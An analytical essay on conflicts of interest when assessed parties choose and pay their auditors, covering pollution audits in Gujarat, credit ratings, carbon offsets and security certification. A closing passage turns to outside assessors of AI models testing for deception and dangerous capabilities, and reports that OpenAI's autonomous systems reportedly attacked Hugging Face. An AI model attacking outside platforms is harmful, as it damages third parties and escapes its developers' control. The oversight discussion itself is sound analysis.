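The average also depends heavily on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations.

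The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit. More honest audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

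Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The four changes came as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. But auditors in the reformed group were already reporting more pollution in the first season, a year before their pay depended on accuracy, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect.

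The bonus probably helped, though. When it began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The researchers had no back-checks of control plants from the first year, so this comparison uses only the auditors' own figures. It shows that auditors reported more pollution, but we can only infer that their reports became more accurate.

Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks work without the other changes. Auditors in the control group became more accurate when the colleges had recently back-checked one of their plants. The plants still paid them, but the auditors had apparently realised that someone might repeat their measurements.

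Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak alone:

- If a regulator only raises the fee, an auditor can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.
- If it only adds back-checks, plants can still look for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency remains valuable.
- If it only assigns auditors at random, plants can still bargain the fee down to less than the work costs, or offer a bribe.

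This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. It does not show how much of the 80% reduction came from no longer letting the plant choose and pay the auditor, and how much came from checking the auditor's work. The back-checks might have achieved much of the reduction even if the plant had still paid.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012. They needed the court's permission to change a system that the court had created, and the new rules didn't start until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them.

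| | Original system | Experiment | From 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The board's software, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed price | The plant, at a fixed price |
| Back-checks at the plant | No | 20% of readings | Not in place by 2019 |

Under the new rules, the plant again pays the auditor, but it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. This removes most of the auditor's financial reason to please the plant.

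The missing back-checks are a bigger departure from the experiment. In 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements. 3ie, which helped fund the study, suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, an auditor who expects no check has little reason to do the work properly. The experiment's results therefore do not show how well Gujarat's current system performs.

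Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but had changed nothing by 2019. Neither state had a system of outside audits to build on. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) now require environmental auditors to be assigned at random, but leave fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits assigned by a project's own developer, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary in Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

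### A very bad starting point

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that randomly assigned auditors do better than auditors chosen by the factory. On this view, the old system was so bad that improving on it proves little.

The trial did show how bad the old system was and how much a reform could improve it, which helped persuade the board to act. But the criticism matters when applying the result elsewhere. In Gujarat, 29% of readings were false, so an 80% cut in false reports removed 23 percentage points. Where 5% are false, the same proportional cut would remove 4 points and might not justify the cost. Auditors in Gujarat also faced almost no oversight, while auditors of large listed companies face inspectors, lawsuits and the loss of other clients.

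Random assignment may also suit financial audits less well because a financial auditor needs time to learn a company's books, whereas a pollution auditor can measure an unfamiliar plant in a day. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than one year. They also note that the experiment lasted only two years, and warn that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

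### When customers choose who tests them

In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions for a fee fixed by the regulator, and drivers choose which garage to use. A garage cannot charge more for a pass, but a satisfied driver may come back for repairs and servicing worth thousands of dollars a year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor up to the sixth was associated with more passes, though the increase shrank with each one.

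Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing method to check whether pass rates were higher in areas with many garages only because drivers there had cleaner cars. For cars built before 1996, mechanics measured the exhaust, and a dishonest mechanic could make a temporary adjustment or test a different car. Newer cars got a computer-based check that was harder to manipulate. Competition raised pass rates more for the older cars, as one would expect if garages were cheating. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody retested the cars the way the colleges retested the plants in Gujarat.

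New garages responded to competition with the most leniency. They had few customers and could not attract more by cutting the price of a test. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave were less lenient. These results fit DeAngelo's theory that an auditor with little business to lose from a scandal has less reason to be honest. They also show a danger in relying on competition to improve audits, because more competition gives a customer who wants a pass more chances to find an auditor who will provide one.

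The New York results also support part of Duflo and colleagues' reasoning about their package. Fixing the price did not keep testers honest because customers could still choose among them and reward them in other ways.

### When borrowers began paying for ratings

Bond ratings offer a way to test the effect of who pays, because the payer changed while the agencies doing the rating stayed the same. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, while both agencies rated the same bonds.

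Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them after S&P began charging issuers. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain the rise.

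S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average borrower $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the borrower, either because S&P expected a higher fee or because the borrower had weaker credit and more to gain from a better rating.

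Ratings paid for by borrowers can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that borrowers share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. It finds that when agencies switched to being paid by borrowers, their ratings became better and earlier predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits in later years.

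Both findings could be true. In DeAngelo's terms, a closer relationship may have helped the agencies detect more while making them more lenient in what they reported. The better predictions of default are evidence that S&P wasn't merely selling good ratings. But if private information were the whole explanation, it is not obvious why that information would have been more favourable for the borrowers that paid the highest fees.

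### Adding a rater that investors pay

Even if most borrowers keep paying for their ratings, a single agency paid by someone else may lead the others to rate more honestly. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) studied what happened to S&P's ratings when Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began to rate the same companies.

According to a CFA Institute (2014) digest, the study covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011 and found that S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in a company's default risk after Egan-Jones started covering the company. Share prices or other market values also fell more when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that investors learned more from its downgrades than before.

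S&P seems to have reacted only where the Egan-Jones rating was lower than its own. Xia concludes that S&P was worried about its reputation, because investors could see that Egan-Jones had spotted a problem first. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so other changes at those companies could explain part of the result. But earlier research found that the established agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative when Fitch, another agency that borrowers pay, entered the market. This suggests that a competitor improves ratings only if it has a reason to be stricter.

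The back-checks in Gujarat had a similar effect. In both cases, the original assessor could expect someone with different incentives to examine the same subject and possibly expose a mistake. In the ratings market, this happened while the borrower still chose and paid S&P.

### Investors have interests too

Ratings are not clearly better just because investors pay for them. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that borrowers pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient than Egan-Jones's and either similarly or less accurate. The differences among the borrower-paid agencies were as important as who paid.

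One reason is that investors do not always want accurate ratings. An investor who owns a bond gains if its rating rises, and one who has bet against it gains if the rating falls. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Tang, Peytcheva and Li, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students acted as analysts and rated two companies after being told what an important client had invested in. The students gave higher ratings when the client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating.

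The students had no careers at stake, but the situation was realistic. In 2013, the SEC sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application for official recognition. Egan-Jones had said it did not know what its subscribers had invested in. According to the SEC, Egan-Jones staff knew some clients' positions, and at least three times someone passed this information to the founder, who was also the main analyst.

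Regulation can give investors another reason to want generous ratings. Some institutions must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they prefer high-yield bonds that still have good ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which is consistent with catering to such clients.

Investors also have trouble paying for ratings collectively, because those who don't subscribe can benefit from what subscribers learn. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) finds, in a theoretical model, that investor-paid ratings are more accurate but cannot take over the market, partly because of this free-riding. In the model, a second rating of the same company is wasted effort, which is hard to reconcile with Xia's finding that a second rating improved the first.

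Regulators and agencies are still trying the idea. Chinese rating agencies were piloting payment by investors in 2025, after several top-rated companies had defaulted, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025). The agencies planned to keep simple summaries free and charge for the full analysis.

### Carbon offsets, where everyone wants a high number

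Finding a better payer is harder when nobody in the market wants a strict audit, as in the market for carbon offsets. An offset lets a company pay for a cut in emissions elsewhere instead of cutting its own. The developer of a project, such as one that protects a forest, hires an auditor to confirm how much carbon the project saves. A registry then issues credits, which the developer sells.

Cynthia Giles, a former adviser to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese think auditing cannot make carbon offset credits trustworthy. They write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that over 80% of issued credits might not reflect real cuts in emissions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), they blame auditors' financial incentives and an "unconscious bias" in favour of the client.

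Their argument goes beyond who pays the auditor. Drilled, a climate news outlet, quotes their point that sellers, buyers and registries all gain when a project claims more credits. Investors lose money if a company's accounts are false, but a company that buys a worthless offset can still advertise it unless someone finds out it is worthless.

Auditors also make many judgments that bias could influence. Giles told Mongabay that she counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025).

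In a longer report for Transparency International U.S., *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), Coglianese and Giles looked at 95 projects that earlier research had identified as greatly overstating their benefits. All were registered with Verra, the world's largest carbon credit registry. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had worked on at least one of these projects.

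In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra objects that Coglianese and Giles picked projects they already knew to be bad from the 2,485 on its register. Verra says four auditors gave most of the approvals where problems had emerged. It attributes the failure of some cookstove projects to alleged fraud by the developer's former chief executive, and says it suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects. It has also scored auditors on their performance since 2024.

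Verra is right that the 64% figure does not measure how often auditors fail. If the 95 projects were spread randomly across the register and each auditor had worked on 25 projects, about 62% of auditors would have worked on at least one of the 95. The figure does suggest that removing a few bad firms would still leave some auditors with failed projects. Fraud by a developer also does not fully excuse the auditor, because audits are meant to check the developer's claims. In a response reproduced in reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor*, Coglianese and Giles say that auditors still cannot provide the guarantee that the market claims for them.

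Verra says that whoever seeks a certificate normally pays for the audit, and asks, "Who else would?" Following the Gujarat model, the developer could still pay, but someone else would choose the auditor and set the price. Verra argues that projects vary too much for a standard price, but a registry could set different fees for different kinds of project.

It is less clear who should assign the auditors. If registries gain from issuing more credits, as Coglianese and Giles say, a registry that assigned auditors could favour lenient ones. Random assignment would limit this, but the registry would still decide which auditors were on the list. Letting buyers assign the auditors would be little better, because many buyers want cheap credits more than accurate ones.

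Back-checks would also be harder for forest projects. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and get a comparable number. The value of a forest project depends on how many trees people would have cut down without it, which nobody can measure. A second auditor could recount the standing trees but, like the first, would have to estimate how many would have been cut down without the project.

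Stricter rules for making that estimate may therefore matter more than changing who pays the auditor. Verra says that an auditor's job is to check whether a project followed the rules, and that its old rules for forest projects needed replacing. It released new ones in 2023, but no project had completed registration under them when it responded to Coglianese and Giles.

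## What security audits show

Companies rarely have the means to check the security of the products they buy or of the suppliers that hold their data, so they ask for a certificate or an audit report, which the supplier has normally paid for. The conflict of interest is the same as in financial auditing, but there is much less evidence on its effects. Researchers can count restatements of financial accounts, but security reports have no equivalent. Breaches are a poor substitute because they also depend on luck and on whether a company attracts attackers.

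### Six kinds of audit

"Security audit" covers several quite different services. In all six kinds below, the organisation under assessment normally chooses the assessor and pays the bill.

| Kind | What the assessor examines | Who relies on the result | Who checks the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Criteria evaluation | One product, against written requirements | Buyers, especially governments and banks | A government body, which issues the certificate |
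| ISO 27001 certification | How an organisation manages information security | Its customers | A national accreditation body |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's security controls | Its customers | Another accounting firm, through peer review |
| Payment-card assessment | How a business protects card data | Card networks and banks | The card industry's standards council |
| Certificate-authority audit | How a company vouches for websites' identities | Browser makers and the public | Mainly the browser makers |
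| Penetration test | Whether hired testers can break in | Mainly the organisation itself | Usually nobody |

SOC 2 reports are common among American technology companies, and only certified public accountants can issue them. A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes the reports as a badge of trust and quotes accountants who fear that cheap, high-volume work is undermining that trust.

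Unlike the other security audits, a penetration test that a company buys for its own use gives testers a reason to find problems. The company is paying to learn about its weaknesses, so testers who find nothing may have trouble getting hired again. The incentive reverses if a customer has asked to see the report, because the company then wants it to list few problems.

### Vendors choosing their laboratory

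From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency evaluated computer systems for government use under a standard called the Orange Book. The government did the testing, paid for it and relied on the result. European governments set up a rival scheme in which the vendor hired a commercial laboratory to do the testing. The Common Criteria, the international standard that succeeded both, kept the European arrangement for all but the highest levels of testing.

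Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, became the best-known critic of this change. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, he argued that it led vendors to shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. He wrote that the laboratories had shown "fairly straightforward pandering to customers' wishes". Because he was called in as an expert witness after something had gone wrong, these cases are weak evidence of how often laboratories pander.

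The scheme has two safeguards. Governments license the laboratories, and a government body reads each laboratory's report before granting a certificate. But in *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and reported that strict laboratories complained of losing business. The complaint is weak evidence by itself, because a laboratory that loses clients might well prefer to blame its own high standards.

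Laboratories also seem to vary considerably in strictness between countries. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a textbook chapter, reports that people in the industry regard German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult and Spanish and Hungarian laboratories as lenient. A German evaluation costs perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. Since participating countries are supposed to recognise each other's certificates, a vendor has little commercial reason to pay for the harder test. Anderson adds that nobody inside the system can discuss these differences publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

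Authorities that license evaluation laboratories can have interests of their own. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote security requirements that suited their manufacturers and had an English laboratory evaluate them. Rejecting the French design would have cast doubt on a laboratory that Britain itself had licensed, and Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that Britain accepted the design.

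Card payment terminals show what can happen without a government check on the laboratory's work. The banking industry required that tampering with a single terminal cost an attacker at least $25,000. Murdoch and Anderson found that a criminal could capture PINs on one model, the Ingenico i3300, by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. The banks' trade body had described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated them, but no government body had reviewed its work or issued a certificate.

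The trade body also kept the report and the laboratory's name secret, which protected the laboratory from its regulator, lawsuits and embarrassment. Murdoch and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing final step. If they are right, the case supports the official safeguards, even though it embarrassed the scheme whose name the banks had borrowed.

Many certified products fail because the evaluation did not cover the part that was attacked, not because the laboratory was lenient. The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, was the first to receive the top rating under an American standard for such hardware. Researchers still extracted the keys by exploiting software that ran on the device but was outside the evaluation. The laboratory may have been right about the hardware. Anderson and Fuloria say that most of IBM's customers did not know how little the rating covered.

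Under the Common Criteria, vendors often help write the requirements too. *Assurance and Sustainability* mentions Japanese firms that sell certified fax machines that do not encrypt faxes. A laboratory that the vendor did not pay would also have passed these machines, so the remedy is to change who writes the requirements.

The older arrangement was not a clear success either. The government's Orange Book evaluators had no reason to please vendors, but without pressure to work quickly they often took two or three years, by which time the product was out of date. Smartcard evaluations may have worked better for a while. Vendors paid for them, but a committee of officials from European intelligence agencies, who had a use for secure products, monitored the results. Anderson thought this informal arrangement had kept the laboratories honest until companies and countries learned to get round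 it. Britain left the Common Criteria scheme in 2019.

### Certified websites that were less safe

The best-known numbers on security certification come from Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. In the 2000s, websites could display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited websites and compared those with a seal to the rest. To judge them he used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited each site, signed up with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs on offer to check them for spyware. (He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

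| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. This could be because TRUSTe certified complicated commercial sites, which have more ways to fail an automatic test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

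The result does not mean that TRUSTe favoured its clients. It could have come about in three ways:

- Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal and applied in larger numbers. Economists call this adverse selection.
- TRUSTe's rules did not cover what SiteAdvisor measured. They placed no restriction on spyware in downloads, for example, so a site could follow the rules and still infect its visitors.
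- TRUSTe went easy on applicants because they paid.

The first explanation could produce Edelman's figure even with a fairly diligent certifier. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, 100 of them are dishonest, and the certifier rejects 50 of the dishonest ones. Of the 950 sites it approves, 50 are dishonest, or 5.3%. If only 53 of the 1,000 were dishonest and a lax certifier approved everyone, the rate would also be 5.3%. Edelman could see which sites had a seal but not which ones had applied and been rejected, so he could not distinguish between the two certifiers.

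His more telling evidence is that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding from any of them that a member needed to change its practices. In its reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe did real work on new applicants, but it could still have done very little about sites that were already paying. In 2014 the company settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

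TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. Sites that SiteAdvisor later judged untrustworthy made up 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed their behavior had not changed. The share may have risen because dishonest sites gradually noticed that the seal was easy to get.

BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more closely and required them to have a good record of handling complaints. At the average rate, about 7 of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, but only 3 were, a difference that could be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBBOnLine's members looked worse than uncertified sites, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Three untrustworthy sites are too few to show that stricter checks worked.

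A strict certifier may struggle to attract members. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 privacy seals and eventually closed the programme to new members, apparently because so few sites had joined, while TRUSTe continued to operate. A site can profit from a meaningless seal if enough users go on trusting it or are slow to learn that it means nothing. In theory, users should learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop buying it.

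### SOC 2 reports with the same mistake

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for getting through security audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of inventing evidence for its customers and steering them to audit firms that signed whatever they received. Delve denies the accusations. The writer, who claims to work for a former customer, based them on several hundred draft reports exposed through a shared spreadsheet.

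In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the drafts and found the same sentence about security software in 493. Of these reports, 259 were Type II, in which the auditor has to test each control and record the result. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from each statement. They also all stated that the company had made no significant changes to key staff during the period and had lost no customers.

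Standard wording is normal in audit reports, but identical facts across companies are harder to explain. If each company had a 5% chance of a significant staff change in the period, the chance that none of 259 companies had one would be less than two in a million. According to deepdelver, some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its own systems. Deepdelver reports Delve's defence that drafts are only a starting point, but replies that the final reports were no different.

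If the accusations are true, nobody looked at the evidence at all, which is worse than judging it with a bias toward the client. The closest parallel is Gujarat, where auditors wrote down pollution readings they had probably never taken. The low price also resembles Gujarat. The writer's company paid $6,000, down from an initial quote of $15,000, and for that Delve offered a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all the money had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

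The customers were partly responsible. The writer admits that the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and that it mostly wanted to get the job over with. Delve's salespeople had reassured it that none of their customers had ever failed an audit. A buyer who wanted to know whether its systems were secure would have taken that as a warning. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones to face the legal consequences.

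An auditor that gets its clients through a platform like this also needs to please the software company that runs it. The audit firm may have hundreds of small clients, none of them important to it individually, and still get nearly all of them from that company. According to deepdelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went through two audit firms. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm that depends on one company for its clients behaves as though it had a single client. A limit on the share of fees from any one client, like the 15% limit for financial auditors, would not reveal this dependence.

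The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has recognised this. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if a tool provider controls the auditor's income or access to evidence, or limits the auditor's freedom to set the scope of the work and report deficiencies. A later article, Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, says that some firms rely too heavily on the platforms, and that the institute is closely monitoring firms that use them to produce large numbers of reports.

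Its main tool is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same kind of conflict of interest as the auditor. Even so, a reviewer could have caught what deepdelver describes by comparing two of the reports, which would not have taken much courage or expertise.

### Browsers that can refuse an auditor

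A browser that connects to a bank's website must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and almost any of them can sign a certificate for any site. A careless authority therefore endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

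A certificate authority hires an auditor, who reports every year on whether the authority follows the industry's rules. Browser makers don't pay the auditor, but they read the reports and decide which authorities stay on their trusted list, and an authority they remove can no longer sell certificates that their browsers accept.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits, and PwC had certified it against the European standard. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, found that the servers it examined had no antivirus protection, the public ones ran out-of-date software, and one weak password gave access to all the servers that signed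 certificates.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and did not tell the browser makers. They found out at the end of August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from his browser, and removed DigiNotar from their lists within days. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The audit had failed to protect users, but we cannot tell from this case why. The auditor may have been lenient, or it may have honestly checked DigiNotar's written procedures without testing its servers.

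In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated signing method and had concealed its purchase of another authority, StartCom. Firefox stopped trusting new certificates from both. Mozilla also announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which, in Mozilla's view, had missed problems it should have found.

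If a browser maker refuses a firm's audits, all the clients that need them have to leave. This is a much harsher penalty than an auditor normally faces when its reputation suffers. In the earlier example of the two audit firms, a quarter of a firm's other clients left after a scandal.

| | Firm with 100 clients | Firm with 3 clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss from reporting a client's problem | $500,000 | $500,000 |
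| Expected loss from shading, if a quarter of other clients leave | $1.24 million | $25,000 |
| Expected loss from shading, if all other clients leave | $4.95 million | $100,000 |
| Chance of exposure needed for honesty to pay, if all leave | About 0.5% | 25% |

Few companies need this kind of audit, so an office that specialises in it may be more like the small firm. The threat works on such an office only if exposure is fairly likely. Exposure has become more likely since 2018, when Google's Chrome browser began requiring authorities to enter new certificates in public logs. Anyone can search these logs and find a badly issued certificate that an auditor overlooked.

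The arrangement also gives certificate authorities a reason to choose an auditor that browser makers respect. An authority that hires a discredited auditor puts its whole business at risk, whereas a software vendor gets the same certificate from a lenient laboratory as from a strict one. The important difference seems to be that browser makers can tell a good audit from a bad one and are powerful enough to act. A small company that asks its supplier for a SOC 2 report can't judge the audit's quality and doesn't have the power to act on a bad one.

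However, browser makers have their own interests at stake. Google runs a certificate authority, so it is judging competitors. Removing a large authority also breaks many websites, and users may blame the browser. Comodo, a far bigger authority than DigiNotar, had a breach in March 2011 that led to nine false certificates, and the browsers kept it. Comodo had reported the breach promptly, which is a good reason for treating it better, but its size probably helped too. Nobody has measured whether auditors became stricter after Mozilla's decision, so the case for this kind of discipline rests on a sound incentive and a few dramatic examples.

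### New testers and returning ones

These cases mostly concern money rather than familiarity. The closest thing to large-scale evidence on familiarity in security comes from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they find in its software. The searchers gain nothing by keeping quiet to please the company, so bounties provide some evidence about detection with little interference from self-interest.

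Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied public bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. They found that the chance of discovering a flaw fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme's launch. By that formula, the chance after 32 weeks is a quarter of the chance after one week. Later flaws earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to hold the attention of searchers, who had strong reasons to move to newly launched programmes. Maillart and colleagues recommend that platforms steadily renew the group of people searching each programme.

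The decline occurs partly because companies fix the easy flaws first, leaving harder ones for later searchers, and partly because many of the early searchers have left. If the same testers had stayed, they might have found flaws at a higher or lower rate than the formula predicts. The study therefore supports bringing in new testers, but it does not show that testers who stay start to overlook flaws or become complacent.

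Anderson gives a theoretical reason to want many testers. He imagines software with a million flaws, each of which would take one tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one flaw. A defender who tests for ten million hours has about a 1% chance of having found the same flaw. (Anderson says 10%, but his figures imply 1%.) He concludes that attackers have the advantage in any large system, because different testers find different flaws.

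Taken literally, though, this model means new testers have no advantage. If flaws turn up at random, another 1,000 hours from last year's team are worth as much as 1,000 hours from a new team. New testers help only if each tester tends to look in the same places with the same tools from one audit to the next.

Suppose a system has 20 flaws and last year's team, whose methods could reveal 12 of them, found 10. The company fixed those, so the returning team can find at most 2 of the remaining 10. A team with different methods might be able to find 6. If it spends a third of its time learning how the system works and finds only 4, it still finds twice as many as the old team could. But if the system is so complicated that the new team spends most of the test learning it, the team might find just one, and the company would have done better to keep the old team.

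Switching to new testers probably helps more in security than switching to new auditors does in accounting. Each year's accounts bring new errors, which an auditor who knows the company is better placed to spot. A software flaw can remain for a decade, and a team that missed it once will probably miss it again if it uses the same method. Experience with a company's systems should matter more when the company constantly rewrites them.

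The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires certain banks and other financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The firm chooses and pays the testers, but the regulator approves the scope and confirms afterwards that the test met the requirements. Outside testers must have the necessary expertise and reputation, hold professional certification or follow a recognised code of conduct, and carry insurance.

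The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the regulator agrees, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. With one test every three years, outside tests could be up to nine years apart. A firm that uses its own staff must still use outside specialists to work out which attackers it should expect.

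So the law deals with the familiarity of employees but not of outside firms, and a bank can hire the same testers any number of times in a row. The drafters may have thought that few firms can attack a bank's live systems without bringing them down. If so, forcing banks to change testers could do more harm than good. There is no evidence on whether the third test finds anything that the first two missed.

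### Measurements nobody has made

Most of the evidence on security audits describes either incentives that should produce bias or failures that fit the theory. Edelman's study has a large sample, but it compares certified sites and does not examine how certifiers behave. The lack of better evidence is an old complaint. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quotes a critic of the American Common Criteria programme who blamed this lack on the programme having no feedback loop. He called the programme a waste of time and resources judging by the evidence so far, and said he would be extremely happy to see evidence to the contrary.

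Some of the missing data would be cheap to collect. A government could send the same product to laboratories in two countries without telling either, and compare the reports. Certifiers could publish how many applicants they reject and how many paying members they expel, and record which companies changed assessor after a bad report. The record of changes would show whether vendors look for lenient assessors. Back-checks on a random sample of certified companies would be needed to show whether vendors find them.

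Insurers that cover losses from cyberattacks could go further, because they see which customers suffer a breach and could ask who audited them, for how many years and at what price. If 3% of customers with strict auditors and 4% of those with lenient ones make a claim in a year, an insurer would need about 5,300 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to allow for the possibility that careless companies choose lenient auditors.

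Unlike accounting researchers, security researchers can plant the errors themselves. A company could add twenty known flaws to a copy of its systems, assign returning and new testers at random, and count how many flaws each team found and how many it reported. The two counts would separate detection from reporting, which studies of financial audits have rarely managed to do.

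## How AI assessors are chosen, paid and tied to the companies they assess

The safety of an advanced AI model, like the security of a software product, is hard for outsiders to check. AI companies therefore let outside assessors test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, whether it deceives people, and whether the company's safeguards would detect either. The company chooses the assessors and decides what to show them.

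On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of two leading AI developers promised to show assessors much more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors stationed in banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman's pledge followed the news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

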